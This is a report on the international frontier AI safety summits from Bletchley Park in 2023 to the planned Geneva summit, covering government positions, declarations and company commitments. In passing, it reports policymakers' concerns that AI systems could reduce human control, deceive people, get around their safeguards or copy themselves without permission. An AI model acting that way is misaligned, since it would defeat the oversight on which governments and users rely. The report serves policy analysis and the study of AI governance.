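# National positions and the international summits on frontier AI safety, 2023 to 2026

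## What the AI summits are and what governments promise at them

The AI summits are international meetings at which heads of government, ministers, AI companies and researchers discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since, and Switzerland is preparing the fifth for June 2027. Governments have endorsed a joint text at every summit so far. At some, governments and companies have also made more specific promises, such as to set up an institute, pay for a scientific report or publish a safety plan. None of these promises is legally binding, so whether governments and companies kept them has depended largely on their priorities a year or two later. The United Kingdom and the United States, two of the countries that did most to shape the series, both changed governments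 within fifteen months of the first summit.

### Frontier AI and the risks behind the first summit

The subject at Bletchley was *frontier AI*. The meeting's joint declaration, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), defines this as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also includes some narrow systems, built for a single task, whose capabilities could cause harm. The UK government's earlier introduction to the meeting, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), justified including them on the grounds that nobody could know how general or narrow the riskiest systems would turn out to be.

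The definition sets no fixed threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a test score, so a model can stop qualifying simply because better ones appear. This keeps the term current, but it also drew criticism. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called "frontier model" an undefinable moving target that left existing models out of governance. He wrote this in July 2023, the same month four AI companies launched an industry body and defined frontier models as those that *exceed* the best existing ones. Taken literally, the companies' definition covers no model already on the market. The British wording, "match or exceed", answers part of Strait's objection by including the leading models of the day, though it still excludes older and smaller ones.

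British officials had two groups of risk in mind. The first was misuse, in which someone uses a model to carry out a biological or cyber attack, develop a dangerous technology or interfere with critical systems. The second was loss of control, in which advanced systems act against the values and intentions of the people responsible for them. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, described two ways this could happen. People might hand over more and more control, because it is convenient, to systems whose aims differ from their own ("misaligned" systems), or future systems might actively reduce human control.

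The list left out bias, discrimination, misinformation and mass automation. The UK government held that other international processes, such as those at the OECD and the Council of Europe, and national policy could deal with these better. Some participants disagreed, and the government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records suggestions that the wider harms might themselves pose an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. Later hosts gave such subjects much more attention.

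### The summits so far and to come

| Date | Host | Name | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea (Seoul), with the UK as co-chair | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France (Paris), with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit | Public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance |
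| 18–19 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit | Sharing the benefits of AI, under seven "pillars" |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland (Geneva), with the United Arab Emirates as co-chair | Geneva AI Summit | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |
| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | AI Summit | – |

Only the first summit had "safety" in its name. In the texts collected in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the participating governments described safety as one of three interrelated goals. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written before the Paris summit, noted that Paris would have a broader scope than the two earlier meetings. Trust in AI was one of its five topics. The Swiss have dropped the thematic label altogether, and officials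 told ThePrint that the name was chosen to fit the ideals of inclusivity and neutrality. The Swiss government's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) includes safe use in one of its two priorities; the other is AI as a driver of prosperity.

The gaps between the summits have also grown. Less than seven months separated Bletchley from Seoul, and sixteen months will separate New Delhi from Geneva. The United Arab Emirates is due to host a summit in 2028, according to its state news agency (*UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit*, Sharjah 24, 2026). That summit would extend the series into a sixth year.

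### How a summit produces a text

A summit starts when a government offers to host and pay for it. For the 2027 summit, the Federal Council, Switzerland's executive, confirmed on 28 January 2026 that it wanted to host and had secured the money, according to the Swiss government's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). It left the final decision to the summit in New Delhi, where President Guy Parmelin announced in February that Geneva would host, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. Federal departments run the preparations, and the physicist Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the CERN laboratory, coordinates them. The Swiss government puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million francs and has ruled out letting sponsors influence the agenda.

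The host also decides what the meeting is about and who comes. Britain wanted a small, focused discussion, so it planned for about 100 participants. About 150 came, from 28 countries, the European Union, companies and universities. France's summit in Paris drew participants from over 100 countries, according to the joint statement in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). A government that invites a hundred countries will find it hard to keep the conversation on biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems, because most of them build no frontier models and have other worries about AI.

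Officials settle the wording of summit declarations before the leaders arrive. For the Paris summit, the European Commission, the European Union's executive, notified member states in November 2024 that it meant to take part and to endorse the results. Ministers authorised it to negotiate on 2 December. National delegates went through drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and received the final version on 4 February. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that every delegation had voted in favour by 6 February, four days before the summit. India's text was also settled in advance a year later. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated eight days before the New Delhi meeting, matches the published declaration almost word for word, but lists the endorsing countries as "A", "B" and "C".

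At that point, a government can mostly only sign or refuse. In Paris the United States and the United Kingdom refused, while 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union signed, according to Business Standard (2025). Refusal carries no penalty. Governments can also join after a summit ends, as New Zealand did when it joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year late, in October 2024. Sources differ on the number of signatories for New Delhi. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations, the list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 entries, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91. A host can also offer several texts to different groups. At Seoul the leaders of ten countries and the European Union endorsed one text, and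 ministers from 27 countries and the Union endorsed another the next day.

### Why governments choose texts that bind nobody

Summit declarations are legally non-binding agreements, a large and growing class of documents. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) defines these as agreements between states, or between a state and an international organisation, that international law does not govern. If a government breaks one, the legal rules on compliance and on responsibility for breach do not apply.

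The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, is working on its own definition of non-legally binding international agreements. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, presented provisional wording that describes a written agreement that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The drafters use "participants" instead of "parties", the term used for treaties. The words "as such" leave room for indirect effects. For example, lawyers may cite such an agreement as evidence of how states understand an existing treaty, and a country's domestic law may make it binding there. The Commission's rapporteur on the subject also wrote in an earlier report to the United Nations that an agreement without binding force can still produce legal effects.

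Governments have practical reasons to prefer non-binding agreements. An American treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, whereas the executive holds that it can make a non-binding agreement on almost any topic without asking Congress. Bradley and colleagues quote John Kerry, then Secretary of State, who told a congressional committee in 2015 that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". Submissions to the Senate fell from about 23 treaties a year under Bill Clinton to five in the first three and a half years of Donald Trump's administration, which partly supports Kerry's claim. In her lecture slides, *Nonbinding International Agreements*, Hathaway adds speed, flexibility and the wish to test a relationship before deepening it, and suggests that non-binding agreements may also be better suited to fast-moving technology.

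That last argument works well for some of what the summits deal with and badly for the rest. Governments that exchange test methods keep gaining from the exchange, so they don't need a court to enforce it. But a promise to hold back a dangerous model puts a government at the greatest disadvantage when a rival carries on. Hathaway's reasons for binding agreements (they are directly enforceable, signal commitment and make a partner's conduct more predictable) apply to that kind of promise. Declarations also have a political drawback, because a president can endorse or abandon one without a vote in Congress.

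The careful wording of the texts reflects all this. At Seoul, governments wrote "we intend" and "shared ambition". At New Delhi, they wrote that they "take note of" one initiative after another, and called nearly all of them "voluntary". But Bradley and colleagues observe that international law itself often relies on reputation and reciprocity, so a non-binding agreement can work much as a binding one does.

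Summits give governments and companies deadlines. The Seoul summit made the next one, in France, the deadline for companies' safety plans, the final version of an international scientific report, and government proposals on how much risk is too much. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes the proposals as an "ambition" of 27 nations. Summit texts have also given political backing to new bodies, including a network of government institutes that test AI models, and supplied wording for later agreements. The British definition of frontier AI, from a scope paper of October 2023, was used in the Bletchley declaration a week later and then, nearly unchanged, in the promises that companies made at Seoul. Lawmakers can use such wording too, and several participants at Bletchley already expected that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis.

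### Three kinds of promise

Statements of principle are the most common product of a summit. At Bletchley, for example, governments affirmed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. Such a statement sets no deadline and assigns no task, so it is nearly impossible to break. Observers can check only whether the same governments later repeat it, stay silent or endorse something that conflicts with it.

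Government promises to build or fund something are easier to track, because readers can look for the resulting office, publication or budget line. At Bletchley, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute and commissioned a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which the other countries present agreed to support. Britain also joined Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others in announcing £80 million for AI projects in Africa.

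The third kind comes from companies. The best-known example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In them, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework, meaning a plan for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from their models. They also promised to set risk thresholds and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Because the commitments are not agreements between states, they fall outside the legal definitions above, and the governments that announced them took on no duty to enforce them. The companies may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly.

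Some promises require action from both governments and companies. Under the Bletchley plan for testing new models before release, governments were to develop the capacity to test, and companies were to submit their next models. Either side could do its part while the other failed, so the two parts need to be assessed separately.

### How to tell whether a promise held

Five questions apply to every promise: whether it was kept at all, whether it was kept on time if it had a date, whether the same parties kept it, whether its content stayed the same, and whether it survived a change of government. The parties can change because companies have joined the Seoul commitments since 2024, as the update notes to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) show, and a longer list can hide an original signatory that has stopped taking part. The content can change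 too, since a body can keep its name but lose half its work. The question about a change of government matters most for anything the British government began before July 2024 or the American government began before January 2025, because the party that made a promise has reasons to keep it that its successor lacks.

The answers give each promise one of four verdicts. A promise is *kept* if the parties did what they said by the date they gave. It is *weakened* if they did it late, in smaller numbers or with less content. It is *replaced* if they dropped the original but another instrument, such as a law or a new agreement, took over its purpose. It has *lapsed* if they stopped, or never started, and nothing took its place.

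For example, the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) announced that France would host the next in-person summit a year later. France hosted it after fifteen months, so the verdict is *weakened*, based on the date alone. The summit's wider agenda does not count against France, because the announcement had not set an agenda.

A government that renames a body still keeps its promise if the body goes on doing the promised work. The promise is weakened if the work shrinks, even if the name stays the same. Statements of principle fit this scheme least well, because a government can drop one without announcing it. The best evidence for these is the next text that the same government signs or refuses to sign.

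## The Bletchley Park summit of November 2023

### Why Britain called the summit

In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and technology executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. ChatGPT had been public for six months, and few governments had worked out how to respond. According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), policymakers were "in a state of panic" when Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced in June that he would hold a summit. His government's white paper on AI regulation, published in March, had mentioned existential risk only in passing.

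Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, the day before he met President Joe Biden at the White House. He wanted to persuade Biden that Britain should take a leading role on AI, and he hoped for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN (ITV News, *UK to host first global summit on AI safety*, 2023). Reporters asked him why the United States would listen to a "mid-sized" country (Verdict, *UK to host world summit on AI*). The following Monday he was due to tell London Tech Week that he wanted Britain to be the intellectual and geographical home of AI regulation (Alliance News, *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation*, 2023). The summit produced neither the regulator nor the research centre.

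Britain's position between the United States and the European Union probably explains some of this ambition. The EU was writing a binding law, the AI Act, on which Britain had no vote after leaving the bloc, and most of the leading AI companies were American. Britain could not set the rules for either side, but it could offer to bring them together. The foreign policy institute Chatham House, in *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), judged that the summit could help Britain assert itself in AI governance if it handled China delicately.

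In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak told the Royal Society on 26 October that Britain would not rush to regulate, partly because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead, he offered testing by a government taskforce. It had £100 million in funding, which he said was more than any other country had spent on AI safety, and AI companies had given it privileged access to their systems. He argued that developers should not be left to judge the safety of their own models and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He also had an economic motive, since he expected a country that led in safe AI to attract jobs and investment.

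### How the agenda narrowed to frontier risks

In September 2023 the government renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Infosecurity Magazine traced the term "frontier AI" to a white paper that OpenAI published in July, after which the AI companies' new industry body adopted it. Some critics suspected the companies of promoting the term so that regulators would leave their existing products alone.

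A team that tests models can deal with some risks much better than others. It can check before a release whether a new model helps people carry out cyberattacks, but it can do very little about an employer whose software unfairly rejects job applicants, because that is a matter for employment law and a regulator. So a government that had built a testing team and put off legislation had good reason to choose misuse and loss of control as its subjects.

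The government justified this by saying that other processes covered the wider harms, citing the March white paper as its domestic example. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, pointed out that the white paper "makes no regulatory changes", so the government was leaving these harms to a process that had not yet produced any new rules.

Sunak described loss of control as the most unlikely and most extreme of the risks, said that people need not lose sleep over it, and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for taking it seriously because the consequences would be so bad and because the developers themselves were giving the warnings. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* lists three reports the government published the same week: its discussion paper on frontier AI, a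 report drawing on intelligence assessments to describe the security risks of generative AI up to 2025, and a set of scenarios for AI up to 2030.

On the first day of the summit, delegates held roundtables on the misuse of frontier AI, unpredictable leaps in its capabilities and loss of control, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme*. Other sessions that day covered what governments, companies and scientists should each do about the risks.

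### The dispute over inviting China

Britain's most contested decision was whom to invite. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed in September that Britain had invited China, and LBC's *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023) noted that the timing was awkward because police had recently arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. It emerged the same month that Britain had not invited 21 of the 27 EU member states.

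Japan objected to inviting China before the invitation went out. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, citing Japan's Nikkei, reported that Japan had told Britain it would not support the invitation. Huw Roberts also counted Japan among the detractors in *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a collection of expert views published by RUSI, a British defence institute.

The loudest British critic of China's invitation was Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister and a member of his own party. HuffPost UK reported in *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* that she wrote to him a week before the summit, saying she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation and asking him to withdraw it. She argued that Beijing treats AI as an instrument of state control and that no reasonable person would expect it to honour a summit agreement. According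 to The Independent, she also wrote that the invitations should have been guided by the same worries as Britain's decision to remove the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network.

Ministers defended China's inclusion in two ways. Sunak argued that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, pointed to the summit's narrow scope. In City AM's *UK minister*, he said that the talks would cover shared risks from frontier AI but not technological advances, which Britain would share only with allies. On this view, limiting the agenda to shared risks made it safer to include China.

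GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* had argued that Chinese AI policy was still malleable and might soon become less so, which favoured inviting China early. But the GovAI group did not fully agree. Chinese delegates might make other governments less keen to come, add to the disagreements, or make everyone else less frank. The group suggested that side meetings with fewer participants could reduce some of these problems.

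Britain's arrangements closely resembled that suggestion. On 1 November, Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke on the same stage. Raimondo said that countries "can and must search for global solutions to global problems", according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023). Wu called for collaboration against the unintended harms of frontier models. The South China Morning Post reported that he also asked countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology publicly available on open-source terms.

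On the second day Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of "like-minded" governments, and Britain did not list China among them. Wu did not appear in the public handshakes or the group photograph. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said the day before that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions. But the Chinese ministry then announced that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting that day, as Reuters reported in *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. A British spokesperson declined to comment. It is unclear whether this was the meeting Sunak chaired or a separate one.

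The compromise drew complaints from China too. Before the summit, the press reported that Sunak might keep Chinese officials out of half of it. The security scholar Qin An then told the Global Times that the "like-minded" countries were forming a small circle around the United States. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher on AI governance, however, credited Britain with creating a forum for broad engagement instead of another version of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies (University of Oxford, 2023).

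### How the United States shaped the event

The Biden administration set out its own AI programme in the days around the summit. On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, Biden signed an executive order on AI, and the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) presented the measures that followed as proof of American leadership. Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech on AI policy at the US embassy in London on the afternoon of 1 November, during the summit's first day, and joined the summit the next day.

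Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity. She also applied the word "existential" to harms that AI was already causing. Her examples included an older patient losing his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman's abusive partner threatening her with fake explicit photographs, and a father being wrongly imprisoned after biased facial recognition. She therefore argued that AI safety must cover the "full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals, communities and institutions.

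Her definition resembled the one in the UK government's introduction to the summit, which had also defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms to individuals, groups, nations or the whole world, including psychological and economic harms. British officials chose to discuss only part of this at Bletchley. The two governments largely agreed on what "safety" meant but disagreed about whether a first summit should cover all of it.

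Sunak and Harris were further apart on regulation. Sunak had presented restraint as a matter of principle. Harris warned that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing and the stability of democracies. She called the voluntary promises that companies had made to the White House a first step and asked Congress for legislation. She also said her government intended its domestic policies to be a model for the world, which left limited room for a global regulator in Britain.

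Harris announced in the speech that the United States was founding its own AI Safety Institute, less than a week after Sunak had promised "the world's first". She also announced that thirty countries had joined an American commitment on the responsible military use of AI, and that ten philanthropies had committed an initial $200 million to work on issues including workers' rights and preventing discrimination. None of this needed the summit's approval. The speech came too late to change the Declaration, which the governments published the same day, but it gave critics of the British agenda a powerful ally.

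### What the European Union, France and India wanted

The positions of other governments are harder to trace, because the British chair's summary attributes most views to unnamed "participants". The European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by level of risk, and a declaration that prescribed a common approach could have interfered with those negotiations. The UK government recorded that participants presented their own frameworks at the summit, including the Act, and agreed that national approaches could work together without being identical. The declaration that the EU endorsed lets each signatory classify risks under its own legal framework.

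Participants welcomed the fact that India would soon chair the Global Partnership on AI, an international body for applied research and policy guidance, and host its summit in December. India endorsed a declaration that included a passage on development and the digital divide, but it did not join the testing agreement that a smaller group reached on the second day. These choices are consistent with, but don't prove, a preference for wider access to AI over closer control of it.

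France joined the testing agreement and agreed to host the next in-person summit. It is less clear what France wanted from the Bletchley text. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* described a "glaring international divergence" behind the polite discussions and reported few steps towards regulation. The Declaration dealt with that divergence mainly by leaving regulation to each country.

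### The Declaration, clause by clause

The Declaration is about 1,300 words long. It opens with the benefits of AI and affirms that its design and use should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". It names public services, food security, science, clean energy and biodiversity as areas where AI could help, and links AI to the United Nations' development goals.

The signatories next address present risks, before they mention frontier AI. They note that people already use AI in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and that it poses significant risks in these areas. They list human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy among the issues that need attention, along with the danger of manipulated or deceptive content, and call all of them "critically important". For action, however, they mostly welcome what other bodies are already doing.

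The Bletchley Declaration is more specific about frontier AI. It states that substantial risks may come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a cautious phrase for loss of control. The signatories are especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation that frontier systems might amplify. They also recognise the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". That sentence was the main diplomatic gain for those who worried about extreme risks, because the United States, China and the European Union all endorsed it. It does not estimate how likely such harm is, and the declaration does not use the word "extinction", which Sunak had quoted a week earlier.

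The signatories recognise that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to national rules. This could include classifying risks "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They mention common principles and codes of conduct, but only "where appropriate". A government could endorse this text whether it had a strict AI law, a voluntary scheme or no AI policy.

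The Bletchley Declaration uses its firmest language for developers. It says they have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and names testing and evaluations as ways to meet it. In the next sentence, the signatories only "encourage" companies to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The declaration sets no threshold at which a company must stop and does not say who would check.

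The governments' own agenda has two parts. The first is to identify shared risks and build a scientific understanding of them. The second is to build "respective risk-based policies", supported by testing tools and public expertise. The word "respective" again leaves each country to write its own policies. The governments also resolve to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. The scientific report that the other governments agreed to support the next day grew out of the first part of the agenda.

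The Declaration closes with the words "We look forward to meeting again in 2024". South Korea was to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, before the one in France. By the standard set out earlier, the signatories kept the Declaration's own promise, because they met in Seoul in May 2024.

The declaration omits several subjects that delegates raised, including military AI and open-source models. Wu had asked for open access, and participants in the first-day roundtables had warned against some of it. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) records the concern that nobody can withdraw an open model with dangerous capabilities after its release. In SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023), the security engineer Joseph Thacker noted that the declaration also does not cover attacks on current models or on systems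 that give models access to tools, where serious risks can arise even if the model is not especially capable.

Delegates also raised bolder ideas. Some suggested that governments might presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, at least above certain levels of capability. Others wanted governments to test models early in training, or wanted an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. The chair's summary lists these as matters for later summits. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) describes a closed final session with Sunak, Harris, the European Commission's president Ursula von der Leyen, the Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni and company heads. They discussed where to set thresholds of danger, and how countries could verify that others were keeping their commitments. Cuéllar called the summit a "major diplomatic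 achievement", but he was writing as a participant. At the time he led the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute whose staff had advised the British organisers.

The original endorsers were 28 countries and the European Union:

| Region | Endorsers |
|---|---|
| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Americas | Brazil, Canada, Chile, United States |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea |
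| Europe | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom; European Union |
| Middle East | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |

### Who and what the summit left out

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations wrote to Sunak that he was missing an opportunity. Connected by Data, a campaign group, coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. The groups complained that the event was closed, concentrated on speculative risks and gave a few corporations a chance to shape the rules (Connected by Data, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, 2023). They said Britain had marginalised the communities and workers whom AI affects most, and described civil society's involvement as "selective and limited" (Open Rights Group, *Letter to Rishi Sunak*). The human rights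 organisation ARTICLE 19, in *AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home*, also called the guest list far from inclusive.

The organisers had tried to address part of this beforehand by holding four events with British institutions and taking questions from the public online. But people who attended a workshop in October could not respond to what ministers and company heads said in November. Civil society groups had some seats at Bletchley, including at the closed session on the second day. Carnegie held one of those seats, so the presence of civil society groups there is weak evidence that workers or affected communities were represented.

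The Declaration discusses bias, privacy and employment before it turns to frontier AI, so critics who expected the signatories to ignore these present harms were wrong. But the governments' agenda for their own work deals only with frontier risk. The chair's summary records calls from some delegates to tackle existing harms with the same energy and urgency as those at the frontier.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, later went further, arguing in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* that the existential concerns of 2023 had often overshadowed the material harms of corporate AI and drawn attention away from enforcing existing laws. This is hard to test because nobody can observe how governments would have acted without the extinction debate. Harris's speech is some evidence against a simple trade-off, since she addressed both kinds of risk on the same day. Britain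 had done less about present harms in 2023, as Edwards had pointed out.

Only three African governments took part in the summit, but the Declaration represented poorer countries' interests somewhat better. Delegates acknowledged that developing countries may lack the means to build AI but will still feel its effects. The Declaration welcomes policies to help these countries build capacity, but it does not specify an amount of funding or an organization to do the work. Britain and its partners announced their funding for African projects separately.

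Berry's argument that a narrow subject let China take part explains China's invitation more convincingly than its endorsement of the Declaration. A narrow subject let ministers answer Truss by saying that they were sharing warnings and keeping technology to themselves. But the Declaration that China endorsed is broad, covering human rights, privacy and development as well as catastrophic risk. Its lack of binding duties and its repeated deference to national circumstances explain the agreement at least as well as its subject does. They also make Truss's prediction hard to check, because the text requires very little that a government could refuse to do.

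The testing agreement of 2 November was narrower and more practical, and China was not part of it. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists only ten countries, the European Union and a group of companies, although Cuéllar wrote that China had signed. China may have refused, or Britain may have kept the agreement for its "like-minded" partners. The Chinese technology ministry declined to tell Reuters why China had not agreed to the proposal.

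## The Seoul summit of May 2024

At Bletchley, South Korea had agreed to co-host a smaller follow-up meeting with Britain. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, in *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023), called it a "mini virtual summit" that would review progress by teleconference and prepare topics for the full summit in France. The summit held on 21 and 22 May 2024 was larger than planned. Yoon Suk Yeol, then South Korea's president, and Rishi Sunak chaired an online meeting of leaders on the first day, and ministers met in person in Seoul on the second. The hosts also added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety.

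### Why South Korea widened the agenda

In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) explained the two new themes, innovation and inclusivity. Innovation meant free and open research, which he expected to bring economic growth and help with problems such as climate change. Inclusivity meant that people should benefit from AI wherever they live and whatever they earn. He named two dangers, a deepening digital divide and fake news made with deepfakes. He did not mention biological weapons or loss of control, although he welcomed the British and American safety institutes and promised a Korean one.

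Yoon's government had held much the same position before the Bletchley summit. In September 2023 it published a Digital Bill of Rights with five principles (freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity), which Yoon presented at the summit by video. He had also called for new digital norms at the United Nations and at universities in New York and Paris. Hosting a summit gave South Korea a chance to lead the writing of such norms, which the science ministry said was its aim.

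South Korea also had an industry to promote. Yoon wanted the country to rank third in AI behind the United States and China, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*. At Bletchley, Korean officials had told other governments that they favoured minimal regulation to avoid hindering the industry's growth. The science minister, Lee Jong-ho, had also promoted low-power AI chips there as a way to reduce the technology's electricity use. Six months later the ministers' statement in Seoul encouraged companies to use low-power chips and build environmentally friendly data centres, the clearest case of the host's industrial interests appearing in the text.

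The South Korean government was also preparing an AI Basic Law, but the draft failed to pass before the summit and the National Assembly had to take it up again. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada described this as a reminder of how hard it is to turn principles into action. South Korea hosted the summit without an AI law of its own, as Britain had six months earlier.

Some observers complained that the new themes diluted what had made the British summit unique, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, saw "some merit" in the complaint. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* also noted lower attendance and somewhat less news coverage, which it described as normal for a "mini summit".

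The Seoul texts only partly support this complaint. The ministers' statement has six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity, and the safety paragraphs are more specific about extreme risks than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. Where the Declaration referred to "unintended issues of control", the ministers in Seoul named behaviours that worried them, such as a model deceiving people, getting around its safeguards or copying itself without permission. But none of the Seoul texts repeats the word "catastrophic". The wider agenda also set a precedent for France, whose officials were already telling CSIS that safety would be one of five topics.

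South Korea has since put more emphasis on industry. Both South Korea and China signed the Paris text in February 2025 (Lokmat Times, *Chinese envoy cites South Korea's AI Action Summit action amid DeepSeek row*, 2025). In July 2026 President Lee Jae Myung went to San Francisco to meet the heads of Korean and foreign technology companies. There he promised to make South Korea a global AI production hub with an "irreplaceable" place in the supply chain (Nguyen, *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains*, 2026).

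### The Seoul texts and who endorsed them

Governments endorsed three texts in Seoul, and companies made two sets of promises of their own. Press reports often ran them together.

| Text | Date | Who endorsed it | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; European Union | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals |
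| Seoul Statement of Intent (annex to the Declaration) | 21 May | The same ten countries and the European Union | Cooperation on the science of AI safety |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | Ministers of those ten countries and of Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates; European Union | Severe risks, thresholds, testing, energy use, access to AI |
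| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | 16 AI companies | Safety frameworks and limits on risk |
| Seoul AI Business Pledge | 22 May | 14 companies | Responsible development and shared benefits |

The leaders' Declaration is short and general. In the text that the Australian government republished, the leaders support efforts to create or expand safety institutes, call for compatible national rules, and "note" the companies' commitments. They also refer to work at the United Nations, the G7, the G20, the OECD and the Council of Europe, which suggests that they saw the summits as one forum among many.

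The same ten countries and the European Union endorsed the narrower Statement of Intent, which declared a "shared ambition" to build an international network for safety science. The network of government testing institutes later grew from this. The statement refers to the testing agreement that a small group reached on the second day at Bletchley. Possible steps included exchanging test methods, sharing information about models and monitoring safety incidents.

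The ministers' statement has by far the widest support and the most detail. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all endorsed it. The law firm Freshfields observed in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) that mostly Western-allied democracies had signed the Seoul texts, which is true of the leaders' two texts but less so of the ministers' statement.

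The business pledge came from a separate event, the AI Global Forum, which the Korean foreign ministry held alongside the ministers' meeting. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom were among the companies that joined it, according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024).

### China's absence from the ministers' statement

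China did not endorse any of the three government texts. The hosts had invited it only to the ministers' meeting, as Britain had done at Bletchley, which explains its absence from the leaders' two texts. It is harder to explain why China did not endorse the ministers' text, since it sent officials to that meeting.

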